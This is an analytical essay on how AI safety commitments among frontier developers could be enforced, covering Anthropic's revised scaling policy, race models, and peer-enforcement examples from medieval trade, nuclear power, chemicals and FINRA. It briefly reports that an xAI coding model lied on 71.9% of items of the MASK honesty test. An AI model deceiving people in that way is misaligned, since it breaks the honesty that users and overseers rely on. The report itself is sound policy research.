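Anthropic's new policy includes the kind of promise a reluctant violator would make. Anthropic says it will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also says it will delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In that case, Anthropic would wait until its own protections were at least as good. The version that took effect in July 2026 keeps a section for commitments of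 this kind.

These promises are weaker than they look, because Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough, and a single reckless competitor would cancel the second promise.

The exception has also grown over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of its policy allowed this if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Under the third, Anthropic starts with the weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead.

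Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company won't follow. They also approve of the regular public risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time. But they think a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic was doing.

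Other critics care more about the broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that it was better to announce the change early than to break the policy later. But he objects that people relied on the old commitment, and that dropping it makes agreements between developers, and with governments, harder to reach. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, though he accepts that the company was responsible for giving a stronger impression. In the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader argues that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Another is astonished at how few people mention the money Anthropic's leaders stand to make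 when the company goes public.

There is a good case for calling Anthropic a reluctant violator of the hardest security rules, because nobody else can meet them either. The case is weaker for rules that require a pause, because any company can pause. The argument then depends on how ruinous a pause would be, and the company judging that also profits from carrying on.

A case at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, looks more like free-riding. Gallagher reports that in August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later xAI model scored 49%, which suggests the company could meet its limit when it chose to. However, a model can improve on one test without becoming more honest in general.

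According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the leaders of the largest AI companies said publicly in September 2026 that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Reluctant violators and free-riders would both say this, so how each company responds when a legislature proposes a specific rule that binds all of them would be more informative. A developer that opposes such a rule can no longer blame its rivals for its own speed, unless it objects to how the rule itself would work.

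### Would rivals slow down too?

Karnofsky doesn't think the race is a coordination problem. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would treat one developer's pause as an opportunity. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion from a mathematical model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*.

In their model, several firms race to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on safety lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hurts every firm no matter which one caused it. But it also delays AGI and reduces the firm's chance of winning the large reward for being first.

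If the industry's total resources are fixed, adding more firms leads each one to spend a larger fraction of its share on speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and the risk of doom when it arrives is higher. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose AGI brings the winner a gain of 100 if all goes well, but there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that brings every firm a loss of 1,000. A firm with no rivals would expect to lose 120 by building AGI (a gain of 80 minus a loss of 200), so it would stop. Now suppose that four rivals will build AGI anyway, and that the risk is 20% whether or not the firm joins them. If it drops out, it still expects to lose 200. If it stays in, with a one-in-five chance of winning, it expects to lose 184. Staying in is slightly better,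 so all five firms race to build AGI, even though each would prefer that nobody built it.

The calculation assumes that one firm's departure does not make the race any safer. If the departure lowered the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 18%, the firm that left would expect to lose 180 and would be right to leave. So a developer that says it may as well take part implies that its participation adds very little to the danger, which is hard to believe of a leading company.

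The model also suggests some remedies. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, they explain that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Mergers can help, and so can a cautious public project that enters the race. Limiting computing power has mixed effects, because giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner but, where there are few firms, may also lower the risk by letting them spend more on safety.

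On this account, Anthropic's old policy could have made the whole race safer if rivals believed it. They had reason to doubt it, because Anthropic could revise the policy at any time. The policy would have been more convincing if an outside body had the power to enforce the pause. But even a convincing policy would help only if rivals responded as the firms in the model do, and Karnofsky expects some to speed up instead.

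Results differ in other models. In *Competitively Irresponsible*, Polborn (2025) found in an earlier model of his own that adding competitors makes a race less reckless, and that the most reckless player alone determines whether a given level of risk can last. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms may release AI too early to gain the advantage of being first, especially when their technologies are similar, but that a firm may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense.

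These models are more useful for identifying what to find out than for choosing a policy, and we shouldn't base a policy on any one of them. We need to know how much a developer gains by being first and whether it believes that a catastrophe would hurt it too. If the most reckless company doesn't believe this, a promise by the most careful one may achieve very little.

### How AI differs from corruption in poor countries

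The largest American and European AI companies operate under courts that can make them pay damages and obey orders, so official enforcement should be more useful for AI than it was for embankments in Bangladesh, and may need less help from peers. But a court can only enforce a law or a contract, so nobody could have sued Anthropic for rewriting its voluntary policy unless one of these had made the policy binding.

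AI has a handful of frontier developers, whose main suppliers are hard to replace, rather than the many organisations of similar strength that Khan and Roy look for. With so few companies, a regulator could place inspectors in every one, which it could never do with thousands of building contractors. But each company is important enough to the economy and the military that a government may hesitate to punish it.

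People also disagree about what AI safety rules should require. Everyone in a village can agree that a contractor should not steal cement, even if some of them profit when he does, but AI developers disagree in good faith about which tests show that a model is dangerous. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but even a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high. Peers can't fairly punish a developer if they can't tell whether it has broken the rule. Some developers also sincerely believe that the world is safer if they stay ahead, so they may break a rule for that reason rather than out of greed, or convince themselves that they are doing so.

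The most serious difference is that some of the harm may be permanent. Khan and Roy want to reduce corruption step by step. A country where 90% of contractors are honest has done very well, and bad embankments can be rebuilt. But average compliance is the wrong measure if a single release could cause a catastrophe. If five developers each have a 90% chance of following a vital rule, independently of the others, the chance that all five follow it is only 59%. Somebody has to be able to stop a release that breaks such a rule, because a penalty afterwards cannot undo the harm.

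## Working out whether a peer will punish a violation

A penalty imposed after a release can still prevent the release if the developer expects the penalty. Whether a peer would impose it depends on what the violator could lose and what the peer would have to give up. Figures below without a named source are invented to show how the calculations work, and anyone judging a real rule would need to replace them with estimates.

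### How much the violator must stand to lose

The expected-penalty formula from the principal–agent model also works for peers. The penalty deters a violation when

(chance of being caught) × (loss if caught) ≥ gain from breaking the rule

The chance of being caught combines the earlier chances of detection and action. The loss now includes cancelled contracts and more expensive loans as well as fines and damages.

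Suppose releasing a model early earns $500 million. To deter the release, the loss from being caught must be at least $2 billion if the chance of being caught is 25%, or at least $10 billion if the chance is 5%. Fines under California's SB 53 would contribute almost nothing to either figure, so most of the loss would have to come from customers, suppliers and investors.

Suppose the developer makes $100 million a year in profit from each of its 20 largest customers. To impose a loss of $2 billion, all 20 would have to stop buying for a year, or ten of them for two years. Each would also have to rebuild its products around another model, which may be worse or cost more.

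Some developers have too little to lose for a penalty to deter them. A start-up worth $1 billion can't lose $10 billion, so with a 5% chance of being caught, its expected loss is at most $50 million. Deterrence also depends on the developer's own estimate of that chance, which will be low if it is confident it can hide a skipped test.

### Who pays for the punishment

Suppose a violator has five rivals, and making it follow the rule is worth $60 million to each of them. Gathering the evidence, bringing the complaint and withstanding the violator's retaliation costs $100 million. A rival that acts alone would lose $40 million, so none of them acts, even though enforcement would be worth $300 million to the five together.

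Economists call it *second-order free-riding* when a company leaves the costly work of punishing rule-breakers to others. If all five rivals shared the cost, each would pay $20 million and come out $40 million ahead. Even two of them could do it for $50 million each and make a small profit. But every rival would rather be one of the three that pay nothing.

Making enforcement cheaper helps less than one might expect. If enforcement costs $50 million, a rival gains $10 million by acting alone but $60 million if another rival acts first. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If the five rivals can't talk to each other and all reason in the same way, each acts only about 4% of the time, and about 80% of the time nobody does. If there were only one rival, it would act every time. Having many parties who could enforce a rule therefore doesn't ensure that any of them will, and it may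 help to agree in advance which one is responsible.

*Making collective action effective* (Khan, 2020) summarises a way out of this problem that the economist Mancur Olson proposed in 1965, which is that one member of the group may value the result so much that it pays the whole cost. Suppose the same $300 million is divided unevenly, with $120 million going to one rival and $45 million to each of the others. The first rival will spend the $100 million by itself. When a competitor copies a developer's model through distillation, that developer is in this position. In Olson's account, a group's leaders can also reward members who contribute, or shut out those who don't, as a trade union does when only paid-up members may do a job.

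Khan criticizes Olson for overlooking resistance to enforcement. A free-rider cheats but still wants the rule to survive, so other people will support punishing it. A network that profits from the violation will spend money to defeat enforcement. The $100 million in the example above is then only the starting cost. A developer with $500 million at stake can afford to use lawsuits or lobbying to make a complaint cost its rivals much more.

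### Dealing with each other again

Companies that expect to keep dealing with each other can punish a violation more cheaply by behaving differently next time. Suppose two developers decide whether to test each new generation of models properly. Each earns R = 3 if both comply and P = 1 if both cheat. A developer that cheats while the other complies earns T = 5. Suppose also that each developer complies until the other cheats, then never complies again.

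Let δ be the weight a developer puts on the next round compared with this one. The two choices are then worth

complying: R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

cheating: T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Complying is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these payoffs the threshold is 0.5. A developer with a weight of 0.9 is well above it, and would get 30 from complying and 14 from cheating.

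Suppose each round has a 50% chance of being the last. The weight of 0.9 falls to 0.45, so complying is worth about 5.5 and cheating about 5.8, and cooperation collapses. Enforcement between peers can therefore break down when developers expect the race to end. Developers who think the first company to build AGI wins for good have little reason to fear what their rivals, customers or suppliers will do afterwards.

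A finish line also makes cheating more tempting. If T rises from 5 to 20 because the cheat might win the race, the threshold rises to about 0.895, and even a 1% chance that the round is the last lowers a weight of 0.9 below it. If everybody knows which round will be the last, nobody has a reason to comply in that round, so the threat of punishment then can't deter cheating in the round before, and cooperation fails in every round back to the first.

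All of this depends on what developers believe. A developer that expects to sell to the same banks and hospitals in 20 years has a lot to lose, even if another company thinks the race is about to end.

Slow detection similarly makes cooperation harder to sustain. If cheating stays hidden for *k* rounds, the condition for cooperation becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. With a weight of δ = 0.9, cooperation survives six rounds of hidden cheating but not seven.

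The punishment in this game is also flawed, because a developer punishes a rival's cheating by cheating too. If it responds to a skipped test by skipping its own, it releases a second untested model, so retaliation that may be fair between two merchants is a problem here. Anthropic's current policy works a little like this, because some of the company's stronger safeguards depend on whether competitors adopt them. A better punishment would hurt only the violator, and it would probably have to come from someone outside the race.

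### The Maghribi traders

The economic historian Avner Greif found a possible reason why people would punish a violator who hasn't cheated them. His paper *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) studies the Maghribi traders, eleventh-century Jewish merchants from the western Muslim world whose letters survived in a synagogue storeroom in Old Cairo. A trader in Cairo could avoid a journey by having an agent in Palermo sell his goods, but the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

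According to Greif, the traders formed a coalition. Members hired only other members as agents, and they never hired anyone who had cheated one of them. If a cheat later traded on his own account, an agent could cheat him without being treated as dishonest.

The boycott was in each merchant's own interest because agents in good standing cost less to keep honest. Suppose an agent has the chance to steal 100. If he is in good standing and has future work worth 80 to lose, an extra payment of 20 is enough to keep him honest. A known cheat has already lost that work, so a merchant would have to pay him the full 100. Even a merchant who cares nothing for the community will therefore hire the agent in good standing, and punishing the cheat requires no sacrifice.

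Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, deny that this coalition existed. They point out that the traders used both Jewish and Muslim courts, drew up formal partnerships, and did business with outsiders. Muslim authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Edwards and Ogilvie say none of Greif's examples shows a coalition at work.

Greif replied the same year with a count of the surviving documents. Less than 1% of their content concerns any legal activity, and he found that the traders used the legal system mainly for compulsory matters unrelated to trade. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, maintains that private enforcement matters in every economy, especially where courts work badly. By then Edwards and Ogilvie accepted that some of the traders had a network of trusted associates that helped enforce contracts informally,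 alongside the courts.

Greif's count is weaker evidence than it looks. If the threat of a lawsuit works, people rarely have to sue, so a court can matter a great deal while leaving few traces in business letters. Boycotts that work as threats are also rarely carried out, so the shortage of clear examples is less damaging to Greif. Later work hasn't settled the matter. The historian Jessica Goldberg describes the merchants using both gossip and legal mechanisms to manage their agents. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small World Networks*, used more than 200 letters to show how tight local clusters, joined by a few well-connected traders, *might* have enforced contracts with little or no help from courts, even when news was unreliable.

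For such a boycott to work, it must be clear who belongs to the group, news of cheating must travel quickly and accurately, members must expect to need each other later, and dealing with the cheat must be a worse bargain for every member. The AI industry meets the first condition fairly well, since it has few frontier developers and few large cloud providers. It may not meet the second, because news of a skipped test may never get out. It meets the third as long as no one expects a developer to win the race and stop needing the others.

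The last condition is the hardest to meet. A Maghribi agent who had robbed one merchant was likely to rob the next, but a developer that skips a test for dangerous abilities still pays its cloud provider on time. Greif's mechanism would work better against a developer that *lied* about its tests. Customers also rely on its word about other things, such as how it handles their data, so they would have selfish reasons to avoid it.

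### A judge without police

Gossip stops working when a market gets too big for everyone to know how everyone else has behaved. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) shows mathematically that merchants can keep each other honest even if no two of them ever meet twice, as long as they all know who has cheated. The next merchant to meet a cheat punishes him, and anyone who fails to punish is punished in turn. Without this information, everybody in the model cheats every time.

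Finding out about a partner's past costs money, and much of the benefit goes to other people. Milgrom and his co-authors solve this with a judge who keeps records and settles disputes but has no power to force anyone to pay. The model takes its inspiration from the *law merchant*, a commercial code of medieval Europe, and from the great trade fairs of Champagne. Each deal goes as follows:

1. Each merchant pays the judge a fee to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him.
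2. If either merchant has one, or didn't ask, there is no honest trade between them. Otherwise they trade.
3. A merchant whose partner cheats can complain, at his own expense, but only if he paid to ask in step 1.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards damages.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay. If he refuses, the judge records it, and future partners won't trade with him.

The rule in step 3 solves second-order free-riding. Merchants pay to check their partners because they want the right to complain, and by checking they learn whom to boycott.

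In one of the paper's examples, an honest trade earns 1 and cheating earns 7. Asking the judge costs ⅓, complaining costs 3, and half of any damages is lost in the transfer. To cancel the gain from cheating, the damages must cost the cheat 6. The victim then receives 3, which just covers the cost of complaining. The cheat will pay only if his future trade is worth at least 6. Each future trade earns him ⅔ after the fee, so with a weight of 0.9 on the future, his future trade is worth ⅔ × 0.9 / 0.1 = 6, just enough to make him pay. With the weight of 0.45 from the race above, it is worth only about 0.55, so he can ignore the judge.

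The historical claims have held up less well than the mathematics. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, write that "there were no private judges" at the fairs. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts, and the towns and the church ran others. The wardens who heard merchants' disputes were the count's officials, and by the 1260s they could fine people, seize goods and put debtors in prison. They also used exclusion. If a debtor had gone home and his town ignored at least three letters, the wardens could threaten to ban all the town's merchants from the fairs.

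Edwards and Ogilvie argue that the fairs also depended on rulers who treated foreigners justly. After the French crown took over Champagne in 1285, it began to arrest visiting merchants and extract money from them. Tax receipts from five of the fairs fell from about 8,400 livres in 1296 to 3,300 in 1298–9.

Neither the fairs nor the Maghribi traders are now clear proof that peers can manage without courts, though Edwards and Ogilvie don't deny that reputation mattered at the fairs. AI companies can already use courts, so it is more useful to ask what a public record of violations would add.

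Gowder (2016) argues in *The logic of commitment* that a court ruling works partly as a signal that helps people act together. Many people learn from it at once that someone has broken the law, and each knows that the others have learned it too. In principle, a trusted newspaper editor could send the same signal. If twenty customers would each leave a developer provided the others did, such a signal could help them leave together.

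A signal that others will punish a violation is less useful if the violator can buy some of them off. In Gowder's computer simulations, legal systems were less stable when some groups had more power than others. He thinks the most likely explanation is that the elite can cheaply bribe one strong group to stand aside. A developer could try this by offering its largest customer a discount.

| What the judge's system needs | Does the AI industry have it? |
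|---|---|
| Victims who know that someone has cheated them | For faulty products, often. For skipped safety tests, rarely |
| A judge who can tell who is right | For a missing report, yes. For whether a model is dangerous, often not |
| A cheap way to look up unpaid judgments | No, though it would be easy to build |
| Partners who gain by refusing to deal with a violator | Some customers do. A cloud provider that owns shares in the developer mostly doesn't |
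| Violators who need future business | Yes, unless they expect to win a race first |

The third row is the easiest to change, but a register is worth little without findings to put in it.

### Farmers who share water and pasture

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that had shared a pasture, forest, fishery or irrigation canal for generations without ruining it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that in most of these groups the users, or people who answered to them, did the monitoring.

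Groups that shared a resource could often watch for violations with almost no effort. Where farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, the next farmer arrives early to get his water and sees whether the current one runs over time, while the current one sees whether the next starts too soon. Other groups paid someone to watch. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined people for grazing too many cows on the common pasture kept half of each fine.

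Penalties usually started small and rose with repeated or serious violations, which Ostrom called *graduated sanctions*. A small first fine shows the violator that someone is watching and reassures everyone else that others follow the rule too. It doesn't drive out a person who broke the rule in a bad year. It is also easy to impose, so a neighbour is more likely to impose it.

Ostrom drew her conditions from comparing cases that lasted with cases that failed, so they are regularities rather than a recipe. Several of them bear on AI:

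- Everyone knows who belongs to the group. This holds for the leading developers in one country, but a foreign competitor may be outside any arrangement they make.
- The people who must follow the rules help to write them. AI companies already do this with technical standards, with the obvious danger that they write easy ones.
- Monitoring is cheap, or comes as a by-product of normal work. Cloud providers meter computing power anyway in order to send bills. Nobody outside a developer watches its safety tests in the normal course of business.
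- Users themselves suffer if the resource collapses. A farmer who overgrazes the pasture has nowhere to put his own cows next year. A developer bears only part of the harm from a dangerous model.

Graduated sanctions suit minor rules related to a dangerous release, such as reporting deadlines. If a developer files a safety report late, its peers could first warn it, then publicise the delay or suspend it from a shared programme. But if the release itself could cause permanent harm, graduated sanctions are unsuitable because there may be no second offence to punish more heavily.

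### Laws far from common practice

Lawmakers can also discourage peers from acting by the way they write a law. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, each firm chooses how far to push a harmful practice, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its costs, apart from the harm that everyone else's behaviour does to it, are

*a* × (own behaviour − preferred behaviour)² + (1 − *a*) × (own behaviour − partner's behaviour)² + any fine

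The middle term is the mismatch cost that leads law-abiding firms to report violators. It can also give them a reason to keep quiet.

Suppose *a* is close to zero, so that firms care mostly about matching their partners, and every firm is at 0.6. The government cuts the legal limit to 0.2 for new firms but exempts established ones. A new firm that obeys while its partner stays at 0.6 loses (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16 from the mismatch. If the expected fine is only 0.05, it breaks the law. Its partner won't report it, because a report would force the new firm down to 0.2 and the partner would lose 0.16 as well. Without reports from partners, the government catches only the few violations it finds itself.

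Now suppose the limit falls by 0.1 at a time. Obeying each new limit costs (0.1)² = 0.01, which is less than the expected fine, so each generation of new firms complies and sets the practice that the next has to match. After four steps the limit is 0.2, and nobody has broken the law. Acemoglu and Jackson prove this contrast between sudden and gradual change for a special case, in which firms care mainly about matching the previous generation and the government catches few violations itself.

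Reporting may also cost something. If a report costs 0.05, a firm that is itself at a limit of 0.2 will tolerate partners as high as about 0.42, because it would gain less from forcing them down than the report costs. Peers then enforce a much looser limit than the legal one. Acemoglu and Jackson suggest rewarding people who report.

A bad law that almost everyone breaks can also weaken enforcement of good ones, because law-breakers tend not to report others, even for worse violations. In AI, a developer with doubtful copyright or privacy practices might therefore not report a rival's missing safety tests. Higher fines reduce the number of violators, but those who remain commit more serious violations because they now expect to deal mostly with other serious violators.

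Peer punishment in the model depends on partners who can see each other's behaviour, lose when their behaviour doesn't match, follow the rules themselves, and can report to an authority that will act. In much of the AI industry, the parties with a motive to report don't have the evidence. Acemoglu and Jackson note that competitors may want to report each other but usually haven't observed each other closely enough to supply the hard information a report requires. A cloud provider is closer to the developer, but it loses little when the developer is less careful than the provider would like.

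A rule that required every developer to protect against state-backed hackers at once might leave no compliant company to report the others, since even Anthropic did not expect to manage it in time without drastic measures. Raising the requirements gradually would keep more companies compliant and willing to report those that fell behind. But a rule that reaches full strength with the fourth generation of models gives little protection if the second generation is already dangerous.

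## What self-policing and paid auditors achieved in other industries

Medieval merchants and farmers who shared canals mostly punished people who had cheated someone in their own group. Self-policing is harder for an industry whose accidents hurt strangers. American nuclear companies, chemical makers and stockbrokers have policed themselves through industry bodies, and the Indian state of Gujarat required factories to hire outside auditors. Researchers have measured some of the results.

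### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, already inspected American reactors, and no law required a second set of inspectors. But the companies that ran the reactors founded one, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, before the end of the year. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the companies supported it because they recognized that what any one of them did affected them all. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other* for the same reason.

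The companies also shared liability for major accidents. The Price-Anderson Act makes every reactor owner contribute if an accident costs more than the responsible owner's insurance covers. Devanney, a pro-nuclear blogger and fierce critic of the NRC, argues that Three Mile Island made the owners realise they were insuring each other. Membership of the institute is voluntary in theory, but he says a non-member plant would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

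The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends experienced plant operators to inspect each plant against standards that the industry helped to write. Between visits, it collects data on equipment, power output and unplanned events, and managers can see how their plant compares with the rest of the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). When inspectors find a large enough gap between a plant's performance and the standards, they record it as something the plant must improve.

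Embarrassment was the sharpest penalty for the companies' leaders. Rees describes an annual meeting at which the institute's president showed the assembled chief executives the latest rating of every plant, by name. The executive with the worst plant had to sit among people who might one day have to pay for an accident there. This gets around second-order free-riding because all the members pay for the staff who gather the evidence, so no chief executive has to spend money or start a quarrel to expose a colleague.

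A company that could bear the embarrassment still had to worry about the NRC. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the institute twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then inspected the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. They quote Rees, who described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

It is hard to say how much safer the institute made nuclear power. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2015), the industry's lobby group, reports that American plants set or approached records on many performance measures in 2014. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained 35 years of experience. Every American nuclear power company joined the institute, so there are no non-members to compare with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that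 in concentrated industries, nearly all the firms often adopt a programme at the same time. A body that all the frontier AI developers joined at once would be just as hard to evaluate.

Good performance figures can also hide a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. In the NRC's *External Stakeholder Survey Results*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, says the NRC's performance indicators had not revealed the long-standing failures behind the damage. It adds that plant owners lobby to change the indicators' thresholds so that their results stay in the best category. The plant's owner also belonged to the institute, whose inspections had not prevented the damage either.

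The institute probably helped, since it had expert inspectors, members with a strong reason to listen and a regulator that could close a plant. Nuclear companies also faced less competition than AI developers do. King and Lenox, summarising Rees, note that government regulation limited it. A company that shut a reactor for repairs did not usually lose its customers to the company in the next state, so its peers could demand more safety without asking it to give up business.

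### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the whole industry's reputation suffered. King and Lenox cite polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

The main American trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no target for emissions. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much. King and Lenox remark that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

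Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but King and Lenox found it never had. One member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox add that antitrust law often limits the penalties competitors can agree to impose on each other.

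King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using a federal inventory of toxic emissions that covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and compared the prediction with its actual emissions.

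Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. This difference stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, but that method estimates the effect of membership only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. The safest conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over these years, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that it would have made anyway.

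Dirty companies might have joined Responsible Care because they found it hard to clean up and wanted help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for *instrumental variables*, which here means influences on a company's decision to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. An earlier draft gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care then costs the company less. Its Louisiana plant is therefore more likely to be in the programme, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana.

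The study found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing between three and four years of progress. The method would mislead if companies used what they learned at one plant to clean up their others. The size of the increase is also uncertain, because an earlier draft, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, mostly found no difference. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

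King and Lenox suggest that a programme of this kind could make things worse because outsiders can't easily tell which members are following the codes, so membership protects careless companies from pressure. In their data, non-members began improving faster after 1990 but members did not, perhaps because campaigners and officials turned their attention to companies outside the programme.

Accidents may be an exception. Members appear to have had fewer accidents than comparable non-members over the same period, 1988 to 2001, though estimates of the gap vary more than fourfold depending on the method. That would make sense, because an explosion can destroy the owner's plant and injure its workers, whereas most of the harm from emissions falls on other people.

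From 2005 the American Chemistry Council required every member to get a certificate from an outside auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. These results don't rule out a small benefit. But an auditor who checks that a company has the right procedures can pass a plant whose emissions haven't changed, and an auditor who checks only that an AI developer has a safety policy could likewise pass a developer whose practices haven't changed.

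King and Lenox also see a difference in what the members were protecting. Fishermen are protecting a stock of fish, which soon shrinks if they overfish. Chemical companies were protecting their shared reputation, which a trade association can do by changing what the public believes, without reducing any pollution.

### Stockbrokers and FINRA

American stockbrokers cannot leave the body that polices them and stay in business. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit *self-regulatory organisation*, or SRO, meaning an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members. It is a supervised SRO, because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, who wants a similar body for AI developers, explains how it works:

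- Every brokerage firm must join in order to trade securities.
- FINRA writes detailed rules of conduct, which the SEC can reject or change.
- Most of FINRA's directors must come from outside the industry.
- FINRA can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or ban it permanently.
- A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

Congress wrote this arrangement into law, so FINRA can impose common standards on competitors without breaking antitrust rules.

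FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people, and had operating revenue of $1.66 billion in 2025 after returning $150 million to its members, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). Most of the money comes from mandatory fees, so a firm that dislikes its examiner can't take its fee to a more lenient one. According to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, its budget includes no income from fines and it does not base pay on them, so its staff don't earn more by punishing more. The organisation as a whole is less independent, since its income rises when its members trade more and earn more.

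In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations of firms and more than 6,500 investigations or examinations prompted by a particular concern. It barred 187 people from the industry and suspended 235. It rarely expels a whole firm. It expelled one in 2025 and, according to FINRA's *Key Statistics*, 19 in the previous five years.

FINRA ordered $154 million in fines, repayments to customers and surrendered profits in 2025, according to a tally by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Member firms had revenue of $776.8 billion that year, by FINRA's count, so the penalties came to about 20 cents per $1,000 of revenue. The threat of losing the right to trade is probably a stronger deterrent.

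The same law firm counted 431 FINRA disciplinary actions in 2025, down from more than 1,300 in 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). FINRA's own totals are higher. For 2024, it reported 730 actions, while the law firm counted 552. The fall could mean that brokers behave better or that FINRA is looking less hard. Neither count measures how much fraud FINRA prevents, and because every broker must belong to FINRA, there are again no non-members to compare them with.

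Two well-known failures show where the system is weak. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market could quote prices in steps of an eighth of a dollar (12.5 cents). For many leading shares they avoided the odd eighths, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares could therefore lose $250 to this gap instead of $125. Academic economists revealed the practice in 1994 after noticing the missing prices.

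All the dealers gained from this practice at their customers' expense, so none had a reason to complain to FINRA's predecessor, which the industry ran. This is close to what Khan and Roy call a networked violation. Thomas says the scandal led the SEC to require more varied boards, with seats for the public.

The second failure was over the fraud run by Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage belonged to FINRA. For years he paid earlier investors with money from new ones, until the scheme collapsed in 2008. This time a peer did object. Harry Markopolos, an analyst whose employer wanted to match Madoff's returns, worked out that they were impossible and repeatedly warned the SEC from 2000 onwards, but the SEC did not stop the fraud. Khan and Roy expect peers to pressure officials who ignore a violation, but one analyst did not have enough power to do so. FINRA later set up a whistleblower office.

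Thomas argues that a fraud like Madoff's would be harder to hide among a dozen AI developers than among thousands of brokers. That is plausible, but having fewer companies would not help when every member profits from the practice, as the Nasdaq dealers did. A dozen companies could agree on weak safety tests more easily than 3,000 could.

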